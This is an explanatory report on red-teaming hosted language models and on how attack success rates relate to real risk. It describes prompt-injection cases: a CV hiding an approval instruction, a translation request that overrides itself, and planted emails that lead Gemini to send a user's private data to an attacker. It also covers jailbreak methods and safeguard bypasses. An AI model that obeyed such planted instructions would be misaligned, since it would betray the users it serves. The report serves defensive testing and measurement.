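# Adversarial Testing of Deployed Language Model APIs and What Its Results Say About Practical Risk

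## Hosted language models and the attacks made on them

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to come next, and by repeating that step it can answer questions, write code or draft a letter. Most users rely on hosted models, which a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google runs on its own servers. Customers send text to the model over the internet, usually through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program makes requests of another. Other companies build applications on hosted models by adding their own instructions, data, tools and safeguards. Some of these applications are agents, in which the model can use tools to browse the web, send email or run code.

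Criminals and pranksters attack hosted language models, and so do researchers who have permission to look for weaknesses, a practice called red teaming. The researchers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts or test scenarios in which an attack reached its stated goal. Developers publish these figures in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Successful attacks in tests harm nobody, and it is hard to say what the figures mean for people who use the products.

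The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks, faced this difficulty in August 2026. Its list for language model applications ranked prompt injection first, as both earlier editions had. Prompt injection is input that makes a model behave in ways the application's developer did not intend. Yet it would have missed the top ten if ranked by recorded incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to block injection, so few clean cases reach a public database and the count understates the danger. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the threat. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) drew on thousands of real cases for the new edition, so the comparison does not rest on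 a small incident record.

### The path of one request

When a worker asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages and add any meetings to the calendar, the request goes first to the server of the company that built the assistant. The server adds a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions in ordinary language on what the assistant is for, how it should write and what it should decline. It also includes the conversation so far, because a bare model keeps no history between calls, and describes the tools the model may use. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, calls the result an assembly, to which retrieval then adds web pages, emails, product reviews or support tickets.

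Retrieval is a small search engine inside the application. *Practical LLM Security* (Harang, 2024), a talk about a year of testing such systems at the chip maker NVIDIA, divides it into two steps. The search engine first finds the stored documents that best match the request, and the model then writes its answer from the request and the documents together. For the email assistant, the documents are the morning's messages, written by whoever chose to email this worker.

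The application now sends the whole bundle to the provider. A filter, often a second and smaller model, may first check it for harmful or suspicious content. The hosted model then computes a probability for every possible next token (a token is a word or part of a word). The service picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process until it meets a stopping condition. Because the pick is random, the same request can produce different replies, and as Harang points out, even an unlikely event will eventually happen given enough attempts. An attack that fails once may succeed when repeated unchanged, which is one reason a success rate means little without the number of attempts.

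To make the calendar entry, the model writes a short text that names a tool and the values to give it. The application's code runs the tool, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. The developer's code fixes the order of these steps in a simple chatbot, but in an agent the model's output determines which tool runs next, and the loop continues until the model signals that it has finished.

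A reply or an action may pass through further safeguards, which are protections outside the model, before it leaves the system. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes one in ChatGPT. When the agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party, ChatGPT either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and has the agent try another way. Other safeguards limit what a tool can do, or work over days and weeks, as when a provider reviews its logs and bans an account.

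Several organisations contribute to a single reply. The standard reference on attacks of this kind is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It notes that a weakness in one widely used model can affect many downstream applications, and that each application can add weaknesses of its own. Testing a bare model through its API is therefore different from testing a finished product, even when the model is the same.

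### Instructions and data in one stream

The developer, the worker and the strangers who wrote the emails ought to have very different authority over the assistant, but their words reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Providers insert labels that mark where each part came from. The labels carry a ranking, in which system prompts outrank the user's messages and tool output should inform the model without commanding it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models do not reliably keep track of these labels. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes the consequence, which is that a model will follow instructions whether they came from its operator or from somewhere else.

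In a harmless demonstration from Harang's talk, the input asks for a German translation of a sentence that is itself a request to forget the translation and give the square root of 144. Of the three replies shown on the slides, one gives 12, one translates the sentence, and one does both.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an attack on older software in which an attacker types text into a web form and the database behind it runs that text as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that it never runs the data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against treating the two attacks alike. It argues that prompt injection may never have a complete cure, because a language model only predicts the next token and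 has no separate place for commands and data. It compares the model instead to a "confused deputy", a program with privileges that an outsider can induce it to use on the outsider's behalf. It advises developers to assume that the model can be confused, make successful attacks rarer, and limit what a confused model can reach. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

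Developers already train models to give the system prompt priority over the user's request, and both priority over third-party text. This makes a model less likely to obey the wrong party but does not rule it out. Some researchers have also changed the architecture. An ordinary model turns a word into the same numbers whether the word belongs to an instruction or to a document. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the numbers for data, so that the two differ from the model's first layer onward. In tests, models with this change separated instructions from data better, even without special safety training, which suggests that the missing boundary is a property of current designs more than of language models in general. The improvement still falls well short of what a parameterised query guarantees, and in June 2026 the OWASP contributor Ariel Fogel still described the problem as unsolved (Poireault, 2026,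 *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

### What attackers are after

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on generative models by what the attacker wants to break: availability, integrity, privacy, or the restrictions on misuse. For hosted models, this gives five kinds of attack, which overlap somewhat because one technique can serve several goals.

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. Attackers' best-known goal is to get the models to answer these requests anyway.

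Hijacked actions affect agents and any application that acts on the model's output. The attacker tries to make the system do something for the wrong person, such as forward a message, delete a file or recommend a fraudulent product. The damage depends heavily on how the developer built the application. OWASP uses the term "excessive agency" for applications with more functions, permissions or autonomy than they need, and moved it from sixth to third place on its list of risks in 2026. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that backs the list, said expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on this risk.

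Attacks on data may target private text from the model's training data, the developer's system prompt, or documents that the application retrieved for somebody else. Data also leaks without an attacker. Harang describes companies that connected an assistant to all their internal documents and then learned how many had the wrong access permissions, because the assistant was very good at finding those documents.

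An attacker can send a hosted model many well-chosen queries to learn about its internal structure, or collect its answers in bulk and train another model on them. Nicholas Carlini and co-authors, whose work Vassilev and colleagues summarise, used only queries to recover the internal width and one layer of commercial language models. A copied model is a commercial loss to its provider, and it can also help the attacker prepare other attacks, because they can study it at leisure.

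Disrupted service is the most ordinary of the five. The attacker makes the application unusable or too expensive to run, for example by giving it endless work. OWASP classifies this as unbounded consumption, along with copying models, because both exploit a service that does not limit how much anyone can use it.

Attackers can also tamper with a model before its release by planting material in its training data. This requires access to the training process or data sources, unlike attacking a finished model through its API.

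### When the user attacks, and when the user is the victim

Willison (2024) complained that people kept using "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking. People still confuse the two, partly because both attacks can use similar wording. They differ in who carries out the attack, what the attacker is trying to do, and who or what is targeted.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. For example, a developer might train its model never to swear, and a user might get it to swear by presenting the request as a scene in a play. The user wanted this result and was not deceived. If the answer were dangerous instead of rude, it would endanger the people the user later used it against.

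In an indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines the attacker as a third party, neither the user nor the AI, who gets malicious instructions into the conversation. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs against the job requirements. Without touching the recruiter's software, one candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. If the model complies, the recruiter gets a bad shortlist and has no reason to suspect anything.

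Jailbreaking and prompt injection call for different defences. A jailbreaker usually has an account, can try repeatedly and sees every reply, but the provider also sees the attempts and can close the account. An attacker who uses prompt injection needs no account. Harang's rule is that anyone who can get content into the prompt is an attacker, so every document store and tool that an application connects to its model adds possible attackers. The risk then depends largely on what the model can do once someone has misled it. OpenAI's engineers borrow a scheme from ordinary software security, in which an attack needs both a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). Willison warns more specifically about agents with a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out.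 Fogel considers this a helpful rule of thumb but no guarantee, since researchers have shown attacks that work with only two of the three.

Specialists disagree about whether jailbreaks belong in the same discussion as other attacks. In his slides, Harang calls jailbreaking "still not a security issue", except on a very loose reading, because the user breaks into nothing and gets only text. Vassilev and colleagues give misuse its own category beside the classical three. The dispute is largely about what the word "security" covers. Jailbreaks and agent hijacking can both lead to harm, but harm from a jailbreak depends on what a person does with the answer, whereas a hijacked agent can do the damage itself within seconds.

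### Threat models and access

A threat model describes an attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. A job applicant trying to manipulate a recruiter's software wants an interview, controls one document, knows almost nothing about the software, and learns the outcome only through an invitation or silence. A research team testing the same software may have its source code, a budget for thousands of queries and an immediate view of each result. If the team breaks the system in 40 of 100 scenarios, that success rate applies to an attacker with the same advantages. The applicant's chances could be far lower, and a criminal group with more patience than the team might do better.

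Attacks are usually classified by how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack the attacker knows everything, including the model's weights, which are its internal numbers. In a black-box attack the attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs. Grey-box attacks lie between these, for example when the attacker knows a model's design but not its weights. Outsiders normally have only black-box access to a hosted model, while its developer can run white-box tests on it. Testers use white-box attacks to see how a system fares in the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary customers use. Black-box access also varies between APIs. Some return the probabilities behind each token and let the caller adjust how randomly tokens are chosen, while others return only finished text. Attackers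 can also make indirect use of white-box methods against a hosted model, by developing an attack on a different model whose weights anyone can download and then trying it on the hosted one.

Many of these methods come from research on image recognition. An adversarial example is an input altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misclassifies it but people still recognize it. In 2013, Christian Szegedy's and Battista Biggio's research groups independently found an effective way to compute such alterations from a model's internals. Szegedy's group, which worked on image classifiers, coined the term "adversarial example".

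### From success rates to risk

Vassilev and colleagues define risk as a measure of how far an event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be if the event occurred. In its simplest numerical form, the risk over a year is the number of harmful events multiplied by the average harm per event.

An attack success rate does not measure how often harm occurs or how severe it is. Estimating the number of harmful events also requires knowing how often real attackers try, whether they are as skilled as the testers, and how many of their successful attacks the safeguards stop. An attack that works once in a thousand attempts will probably fail every time for a tester who tries it fifty times, but it would succeed about a hundred times in a hundred thousand attempts. Severity can also differ between applications with the same success rate. Two applications might each follow 10 of 100 planted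 instructions, but a successful attack could do more harm in one that can make payments than in one that summarises public news.

Test results can also understate or overstate the practical risk. Vassilev and colleagues warn that evaluations may miss weaknesses that someone with more time, resources or luck would find, and that a result holds only for the moment of the test. A test on a bare model can overstate the risk because it leaves out the confirmations, permission limits and monitoring that protect a finished product. What can we infer from a measured attack success rate about how often people come to harm, and how badly?

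## How an attack on a hosted model is run

Before an attack begins, testers choose what counts as success, which version of the system to attack, and how long to keep trying. The attack success rate depends on these choices, so two teams can test the same model in the same week and get very different rates without either making a mistake.

### The stages of a test campaign

Testers start with a goal and a threat model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), a contest for outside researchers, had an unusually exact goal, so judges did not have to decide afterwards what counted as a jailbreak. Entrants looked for one prompt that would get GPT-5.5 to answer all five questions on biological safety, from a clean chat and without setting off moderation. Only attacks on the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, counted. A prompt that worked on only four questions did not meet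 the goal, although OpenAI could still pay for a partial result.

The testers then choose an interface. They can use the bare API, where they write nearly everything the model reads, add a developer's system prompt to their calls, or attack the finished product with its filters, retrieval and tools in place. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing the finished product as a black box with a single entry point, much as a user would encounter it. Bare-API tests are easier to automate and to compare across models, which is probably one reason most benchmarks use them.

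For a pilot on two public-facing chatbots, the GovTech team collected 1,600 basic prompts and applied attack templates to them to make 33,600 more. That produces too many replies for people to read carefully, so a program has to judge them. This can be simple in tests of agents, where the program only checks whether the forbidden action took place. Free text is harder to judge. If a refund chatbot answers a message about self-harm kindly and safely, a standard safety filter would pass the reply, but the operator may have wanted the chatbot to decline the subject altogether. GovTech used a second language model to decide whether each chatbot had refused. The team advises checking any such judge against human ratings, because its mistakes become errors in the measured success rate.

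In a static test, testers run a fixed set of prompts once and stop. An adaptive attacker reads the results, changes the attempts that failed and tries again until the budget of calls, hours or money runs out.

The campaign ends with a report to the provider. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google's staff reproduce each new attack, check that it is not a duplicate and assign it to an owner. They then generate variants and run them against products such as Gmail and Docs, with and without a given defence, to see how much that defence contributes.

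### Where the attempts come from

Human testers can work through the same interface as any customer. This requires skilled people's time, and the amount they spend matters most when they find nothing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes two outside teams that attacked the model's safeguards against cyber misuse by hand. One spent roughly 100 hours and completed a single task, with prompting so specific that Anthropic does not expect it to work readily on other tasks. The other spent about 16 hours and completed none, which is much weaker evidence of safety than if it had completed none in 100 hours.

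Skilled testers at the UK's AI Security Institute also now take longer to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of forbidden request, though they got past the safeguards of every system they tested, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). Staff at Google DeepMind found their first successful injections against Gemini by hand. They soon stopped relying on manual attacks because new versions of the model arrived too quickly and its replies varied too much from one run to the next, according to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

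A language model can carry out the attack instead, writing an attempt, reading the reply and revising, again through the ordinary interface. The tester pays for calls to both models and needs an attacking model that will not refuse the work. In its own tests of Opus 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic used an attacking model without the usual training to refuse, which most outsiders do not have. That model had up to 400 calls, was told whenever a safeguard blocked it, and could return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Automated attackers do not tire, but they need a clear signal of progress and may keep refining a poor idea.

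Testers can also develop an attack on an open-weight model, which they can download, before trying it on a hosted one. Access to the weights lets them calculate which changes to a prompt make the wanted output more likely. This takes computing hardware and some expertise, but the hosted model's provider sees nothing until the testers try the prompt there. The prompt may fail on a model it was not made for. Methods that use the weights are also not always worth the extra work. Shi and colleagues tried a well-known one but dropped it because a method that needs only probability scores was more efficient.

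Testers also reuse attacks across hosted models. Anthropic's coding tests of Opus 5 used an attacking system from the security company Gray Swan that had learned its methods on earlier models. A low success rate in those tests might partly reflect the age of the attacks.

Sending the same request repeatedly takes the least skill and requires only one more call per attempt. It relies on the randomness of the model's replies, so it fails if the model's chance of complying is practically zero. Dozens of identical requests are also easy to spot in a log. Repetition suits a jailbreaker, who can see each reply, better than someone who has planted an instruction in a stranger's email and may never learn what the assistant did with it.

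### Google's automated attacks on Gemini

Google has published an unusually detailed account of one such campaign in the paper by Shi and colleagues and in a shorter post, *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*. In the main scenario, a user mentions something private to an assistant, such as a passport number, and later asks it to summarise their last email. The attacker wrote that email to make the assistant send the number to an address the attacker controls. The attacker cannot see the conversation and does not know the number.

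Shi and colleagues state the goal mathematically. Let *x* be the text the attacker plants, *u* the user's side of the conversation, *d* the private data and *M* the model. A checking function *A* gives 1 if the model's output makes the right tool call with the private data in it, and 0 otherwise. The attacker wants the *x* that maximises

E[ *A*( *M*(*u*, *d*, *x*), *d* ) ],

where E is the average over all the conversations and private data that the planted text might meet. A text that works on one conversation only is therefore nearly worthless. Since nobody knows the true range of conversations, the team invented 2,000 for each scenario, developed the attacks on some of them and kept others back for the final measurement. The standard for success was strict. If the assistant merely wrote the command out as text without making the call, the attack had failed.

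The team then needed a feedback signal. This attacker needs the model to make one exact call, whereas a jailbreaker can accept many versions of a forbidden answer, and knowing only whether an attempt succeeded reveals little about how close it came. Two of the three main attack methods therefore used the model's probability scores, which rise as the model gets closer to making the call. The third used only the model's text, which is all that customers of many APIs can see, and measured how closely that text resembled the intended call.

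For each method, the team reported the success rate of its best text on 500 held-out conversations and the number of queries used to develop that text. In every setting, at least one method succeeded in more than 70% of the test conversations against a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash with no defences against injection. Developing a highly successful text cost the attacker less than $10. Picking the best of several texts by their scores on the final test slightly overstates the attack's success rate, but chance does not explain a single text working on hundreds of unseen conversations.

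Success rates measured with old attacks can understate how vulnerable a new model is. Google trained Gemini 2.5 to resist injection and first tested it on 1,799 prompts containing attacks made for Gemini 2.0. The success rate fell from 92% on the old model to 18% on the new one. The team then developed new attacks against Gemini 2.5, and the best method succeeded in 94.6% of test conversations in a scenario involving calendar entries. The two tests used different scenarios, so adapting the attacks may not explain the whole gap, but the team concluded that the 18% figure would have misled them.

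Adapting an attack to the defence did not always help. The team tried three attack methods against eight added defences on Gemini 2.0, and the adapted attacks did at least as well as the older ones in 16 of the 24 combinations and worse in the other eight. The team suspects that some defences disrupt the feedback an attacker relies on without making the model any safer, in which case an attack developed elsewhere can still succeed. A careful tester would therefore run both adapted and older attacks.

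These figures describe a model that has already read the malicious text. The team assumed that the assistant always retrieved the email, used no rate limits or monitoring, and left out the guardrails that surround Gemini in public use. When the team added a warning against exposing private information after the retrieved text, the 94.6% figure fell to 6.2%. Not every product could use such a warning, because people sometimes want an assistant to pass on their details.

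### The same model in an API and an app

Anthropic ran many of its safety tests on Opus 5 twice, once through the bare API with no system prompt and once with a near-final version of the system prompt for its consumer app, claude.ai. The model replied harmlessly to 96.34% of single harmful requests without the prompt and 98.54% with it, so the failure rate fell by more than half. In longer simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share that Anthropic judged appropriate throughout rose from 69% without the prompt to 90% with it (±9 points each). For longer conversations about election misuse, the share was 91% with or without the prompt.

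Most of the difference probably comes from the app's system prompt. Before the release, Anthropic's reviewers noticed that Opus 5 gave overlong answers to people in distress and sometimes speculated about diagnoses. They added directions to be concise where appropriate, avoid naming methods of self-harm, and send people to professionals. A developer who calls the bare API gets none of these directions and has to write their own. The extra caution also raised refusals of harmless requests slightly, from 0.09% to 0.47%.

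The comparison does not isolate the effect of the system prompt, because Opus 5 can write out reasoning before it replies. The API figures average runs with and without this reasoning, whereas the app always has it on. Both sets of figures also exclude the live filters and later monitoring that Anthropic uses in production. A jailbreak that works through the API may therefore fail in the app, and neither result shows whether it would work with the production safeguards running.

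### What production adds

Limits on use make some attacks impractical and hardly affect others. At one request per second, the 2,160 queries behind Google's 94.6% result would take 36 minutes, while the longest search in the same comparison, with 125,188 queries, would take about 35 hours. Consumer subscriptions can have much tighter limits. When Anthropic put its Claude Fable 5 model back on sale in July 2026, most subscribers could use up to half their weekly allowance on it for the first week, then had to pay with credits. Attackers can try to spread the work over many accounts, so OpenAI (2026) invites researchers to report ways around its bans and controls on automated use as flaws in their own right.

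Providers cannot always verify who their ordinary customers are. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that when the US government ordered the company in June to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, it had to shut everybody out because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Customers who want weaker safeguards face closer scrutiny. In a 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic said it manually reviews their legitimacy, policy compliance and information security. A criminal would need a convincing front organisation to pass. The vetting also makes it hard for other researchers to repeat tests run with special access.

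Each failed attempt also leaves a record in the provider's logs, and a provider that studies them may ban the account and learn to block the technique. A real attacker then loses the work put into the technique, and an independent tester cannot collect the rest of the sample. Anthropic calls the threat model behind its own injection tests "deliberately permissive" partly because its test attackers get many attempts per scenario, while in the real world each further attempt raises the chance of detection.

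Changes the provider makes behind the interface are the hardest to allow for. The government's order in June followed a report that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Within weeks Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small model that screens requests, and it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anyone who repeated Amazon's test in July would have got a very different result under the same model name. Fable 5 also passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. A test script that ignored the notice would record the older model's answers as Fable 5's.

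Confusion over which model answered has already affected a public jailbreak claim. Eduard Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that in June 2026, after a researcher said they had jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that some of the outputs had not come from that model.

Anthropic announced its new classifier, but many changes go unannounced. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that honest providers alter a model's output through undocumented settings, including how randomly the service picks tokens and what default system prompt it adds. Resellers can also profit by charging for an expensive model and supplying a cheap one. *KBF* (2026) tests for this by comparing a reseller's answers with those of the official API. In trials on 16 commercial endpoints, the method detected all 155 substitutions that would have been profitable and raised no false alarms in 16 control comparisons.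 However, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest seller could evade an audit by recognising unusual test queries and sending only those to the genuine model. A published attack success rate therefore needs a date, a model version and the name of the provider or reseller.

### Rules for testers

Independent testers often work without knowing whether they have permission. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) found that developers said they supported outside research but did not explain when a test would break their usage policies. OpenAI often enforced its policies loosely, but this did little to reassure researchers, who could still lose their accounts. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued that the implied threat of a ban was discouraging safety research.

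The legal position in the United States is only partly clearer. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. Ilona Cohen of the bug bounty company HackerOne said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy does not necessarily cover all AI research. In January 2026 HackerOne launched its own safe harbour (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI testing and to support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorised work. Participation is voluntary, so a tester has to check whether each company has adopted it.

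*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 vendors. Of these, 36% had no public channel for reporting a flaw, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Among the policies that mentioned AI, 67% contained a safe-harbour clause, compared with 18% of the rest. Model extraction was in scope in 90% of the policies that mentioned AI, prompt injection in 71% and jailbreaking in 27%.

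Companies show the same reluctance about jailbreaks in their bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to assess, and that staff struggle to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. Google also excluded prompt injection when it relaunched its programme in October 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Yet Gavish says the programme rewards researchers who discover new attacks that use indirect injection. Both accounts can be true if Google pays for a harmful effect on a user but not for the injection alone.

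OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks but accepts prompt injections that hijack a user's agent, provided they work at least half the time. This threshold keeps staff from investigating flukes, but it also excludes an injection that works one time in ten, which could do a lot of harm if an attacker sent it to thousands of people.

Companies pay for the most serious jailbreaks, mostly through private programmes. OpenAI has turned its biology contest into a continuing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak that extracts detailed information on biological threats, and gives accepted researchers free access to a copy of its latest system. In return, they sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not publish a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

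People who find ordinary security flaws usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the company privately, allow time for a repair and then publish. Under its policy for such flaws, Anthropic supports publication and asks only to agree on the timing, CyberScoop reports. Britain's cyber and AI security agencies have broadly welcomed bounty and disclosure programmes for ways around AI safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. But as long as the paid programmes keep their findings confidential, the public record will probably lack some of the best attacks.

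A provider that receives a report still has to decide how urgent it is. Anthropic has drafted a five-level scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. It scores how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort an attack would take, and how easily others could find the technique. For example, a jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software, would have rated as serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner already detects the flaw.

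## How attack success is counted

A test campaign produces a list of attempts, each marked as a success or a failure. Researchers summarize the list as a single percentage, the attack success rate, but they calculate it in at least three ways.

The per-attempt rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts. A scenario is one task or forbidden request with one goal for the attacker, and the per-scenario rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The success rate within *k* attempts is the chance that an attacker who gets *k* tries at a scenario succeeds at least once, averaged over scenarios. When *k* is the number of attempts the test made at each scenario, this equals the per-scenario rate.

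Suppose a tester makes 20 attempts at each of ten scenarios.

| Scenario | Successes in 20 attempts | Broken at least once? | Chance of success within 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | Yes | Nearly 100% |
| B | 4 | Yes | 72% |
| C | 1 | Yes | 25% |
| D to J (seven scenarios) | 0 each | No | 0% |
| All ten | 20 of 200 (10%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 20% on average |

The tester could truthfully report an attack success rate of 10%, 20% or 30%. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as jailbroken only if all *k* attempts succeed. That measure would give about 2% in this example, because only scenario A has any chance of five successes in a row.

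The success rate within *k* attempts is the relevant measure for a jailbreaker, who needs only one answer that works. The per-attempt rate matters more to someone who plants an instruction on a web page that many agents will read, because it is closer to the share of those agents that would follow it.

Anthropic reports both per-attempt and per-scenario rates for Claude Opus 5. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, attacks succeeded in 0.54% of attempts, but they succeeded at least once in 1 of 14 scenarios, or 7%. With 200 attempts per scenario, 0.54% is about 15 successes, all in the same scenario. The two rates can also move in opposite directions. When Anthropic turned on its injection detectors in coding tests of another model, Claude Mythos 5, the per-attempt rate fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from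 8 to 11 out of 40. Both changes may be due to chance, but anyone who saw only one of them would misjudge the detectors' effect.

Even the per-attempt rate depends on what counts as an attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which people could try an attack, look at the agent's reply, and then decide whether to submit the attack for judging. After the organisers removed duplicates, there were 271,588 tries, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes, which gives a success rate of 3.2% per try or 12.8% per submission. The lower rate counts every unsubmitted try as a failure, although nobody judged it. The higher rate leaves out most of the attempts that people could see had failed.

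The success rate also depends on whether attacks that never reach the model are counted. In browser tests of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic counted only the planted instructions that the model had viewed. Including pages it never opened would have lowered the rate without making the model any better at resisting attacks.

### What repeated attempts add

If every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and no attempt affects another, the chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

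1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

The chance of at least one success grows quickly with repeated attempts, even when *p*, the chance of success on each attempt, is small. If *p* is 1%, a request has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) takes the figure of 392 from a published comparison that reported a success rate of 89% for a new jailbreak and 31% for an older one. The new method drew 392 replies for each request and kept the most promising, while the older method drew one.

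Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests without any jailbreak to a small Llama 2 model. They drew 50 replies to each request, with the model set to choose its words very randomly. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, although with a different judge. Some of the apparent power of elaborate jailbreaks may therefore come from the number of tries.

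The formula can be tested against developers' published figures, because some give the success rate both at one attempt and after many. The first three rows below come from a benchmark of planted instructions that Anthropic built with Gray Swan and others. The last two come from Anthropic's tests with an automated attacker. All the Claude models were tested without safeguards.

| Model and test | Rate at one attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula predicts | Reported |
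|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, coding | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |

The formula's predictions are too high every time. Rounding could account for most of the gap for Opus 5, since a true rate of 0.15% would give a prediction of 2.2%, but it cannot explain the larger gaps.

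The main reason is probably that scenarios differ in difficulty. In the invented example, the average success rate was 10%. If every scenario had that rate, an attacker would be expected to break 88% of them within 20 attempts, but the tester broke 30%. Scenario A's 15 successes raised the average a lot but broke only one scenario. The figures for Opus 4.6 fit the same pattern. If about 23% of attempts succeeded in each of 11 scenarios and none succeeded in the other three, the average would be 17.8%, and the share of broken scenarios would never exceed 78.6%, however many attempts the attacker made.

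Attempts also resemble one another. An attacker who rewords one idea 200 times gains much less than one who tries 200 unrelated ideas, because a model that has learned to resist the idea will resist most of its variants. An attacker who improves with each failure should instead do better than the formula predicts. Anthropic's automated attacker adapted in this way, but its results still fell well short of the prediction.

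Applying the formula to each request separately, instead of to the average, accounts for differences in difficulty but creates an error in the opposite direction. A request with a 1 in 500 chance of success per attempt will most likely show no successes in 100 attempts. The formula then gives it a zero chance of success for any number of attempts, although 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once about 86% of the time.

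Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found a way round this. They assume that the success probabilities of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, *α* and *β*. For a large number of attempts *N*, the share of requests broken at least once is then approximately

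1 − *C* × *N*^(−*α*),

where *C* is a constant that depends on *α* and *β*. A small *α* means that many requests are almost impossible to break, so the unbroken share shrinks slowly. If *α* were 0.5 and 40% of requests were unbroken after 100 attempts, about 13% would still be unbroken after 1,000.

Feng and colleagues made 100 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests and used the results to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, their estimates were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the formula applied request by request. They tested only two target models, and the fitted numbers apply only to the requests, attack, model and judge that produced them.

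Their experiments also show that an attack that works better with one attempt may do worse with many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, prompts from a model trained to write jailbreaks did better at first than random changes to the letters of a request. By 15 attempts the random changes were ahead, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the trained model. A test with one attempt per request would therefore give the wrong ranking to anyone facing an attacker who keeps trying.

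### Deciding whether an attack worked

All of these rates depend on a person or program deciding which attempts succeeded. Early jailbreak studies often used keyword matching, in which a program searches the reply for typical refusal phrases and counts a success if it finds none. This costs almost nothing and always gives the same result for the same reply, but it also counts nonsense, evasions and replies that only repeat the question as successes.

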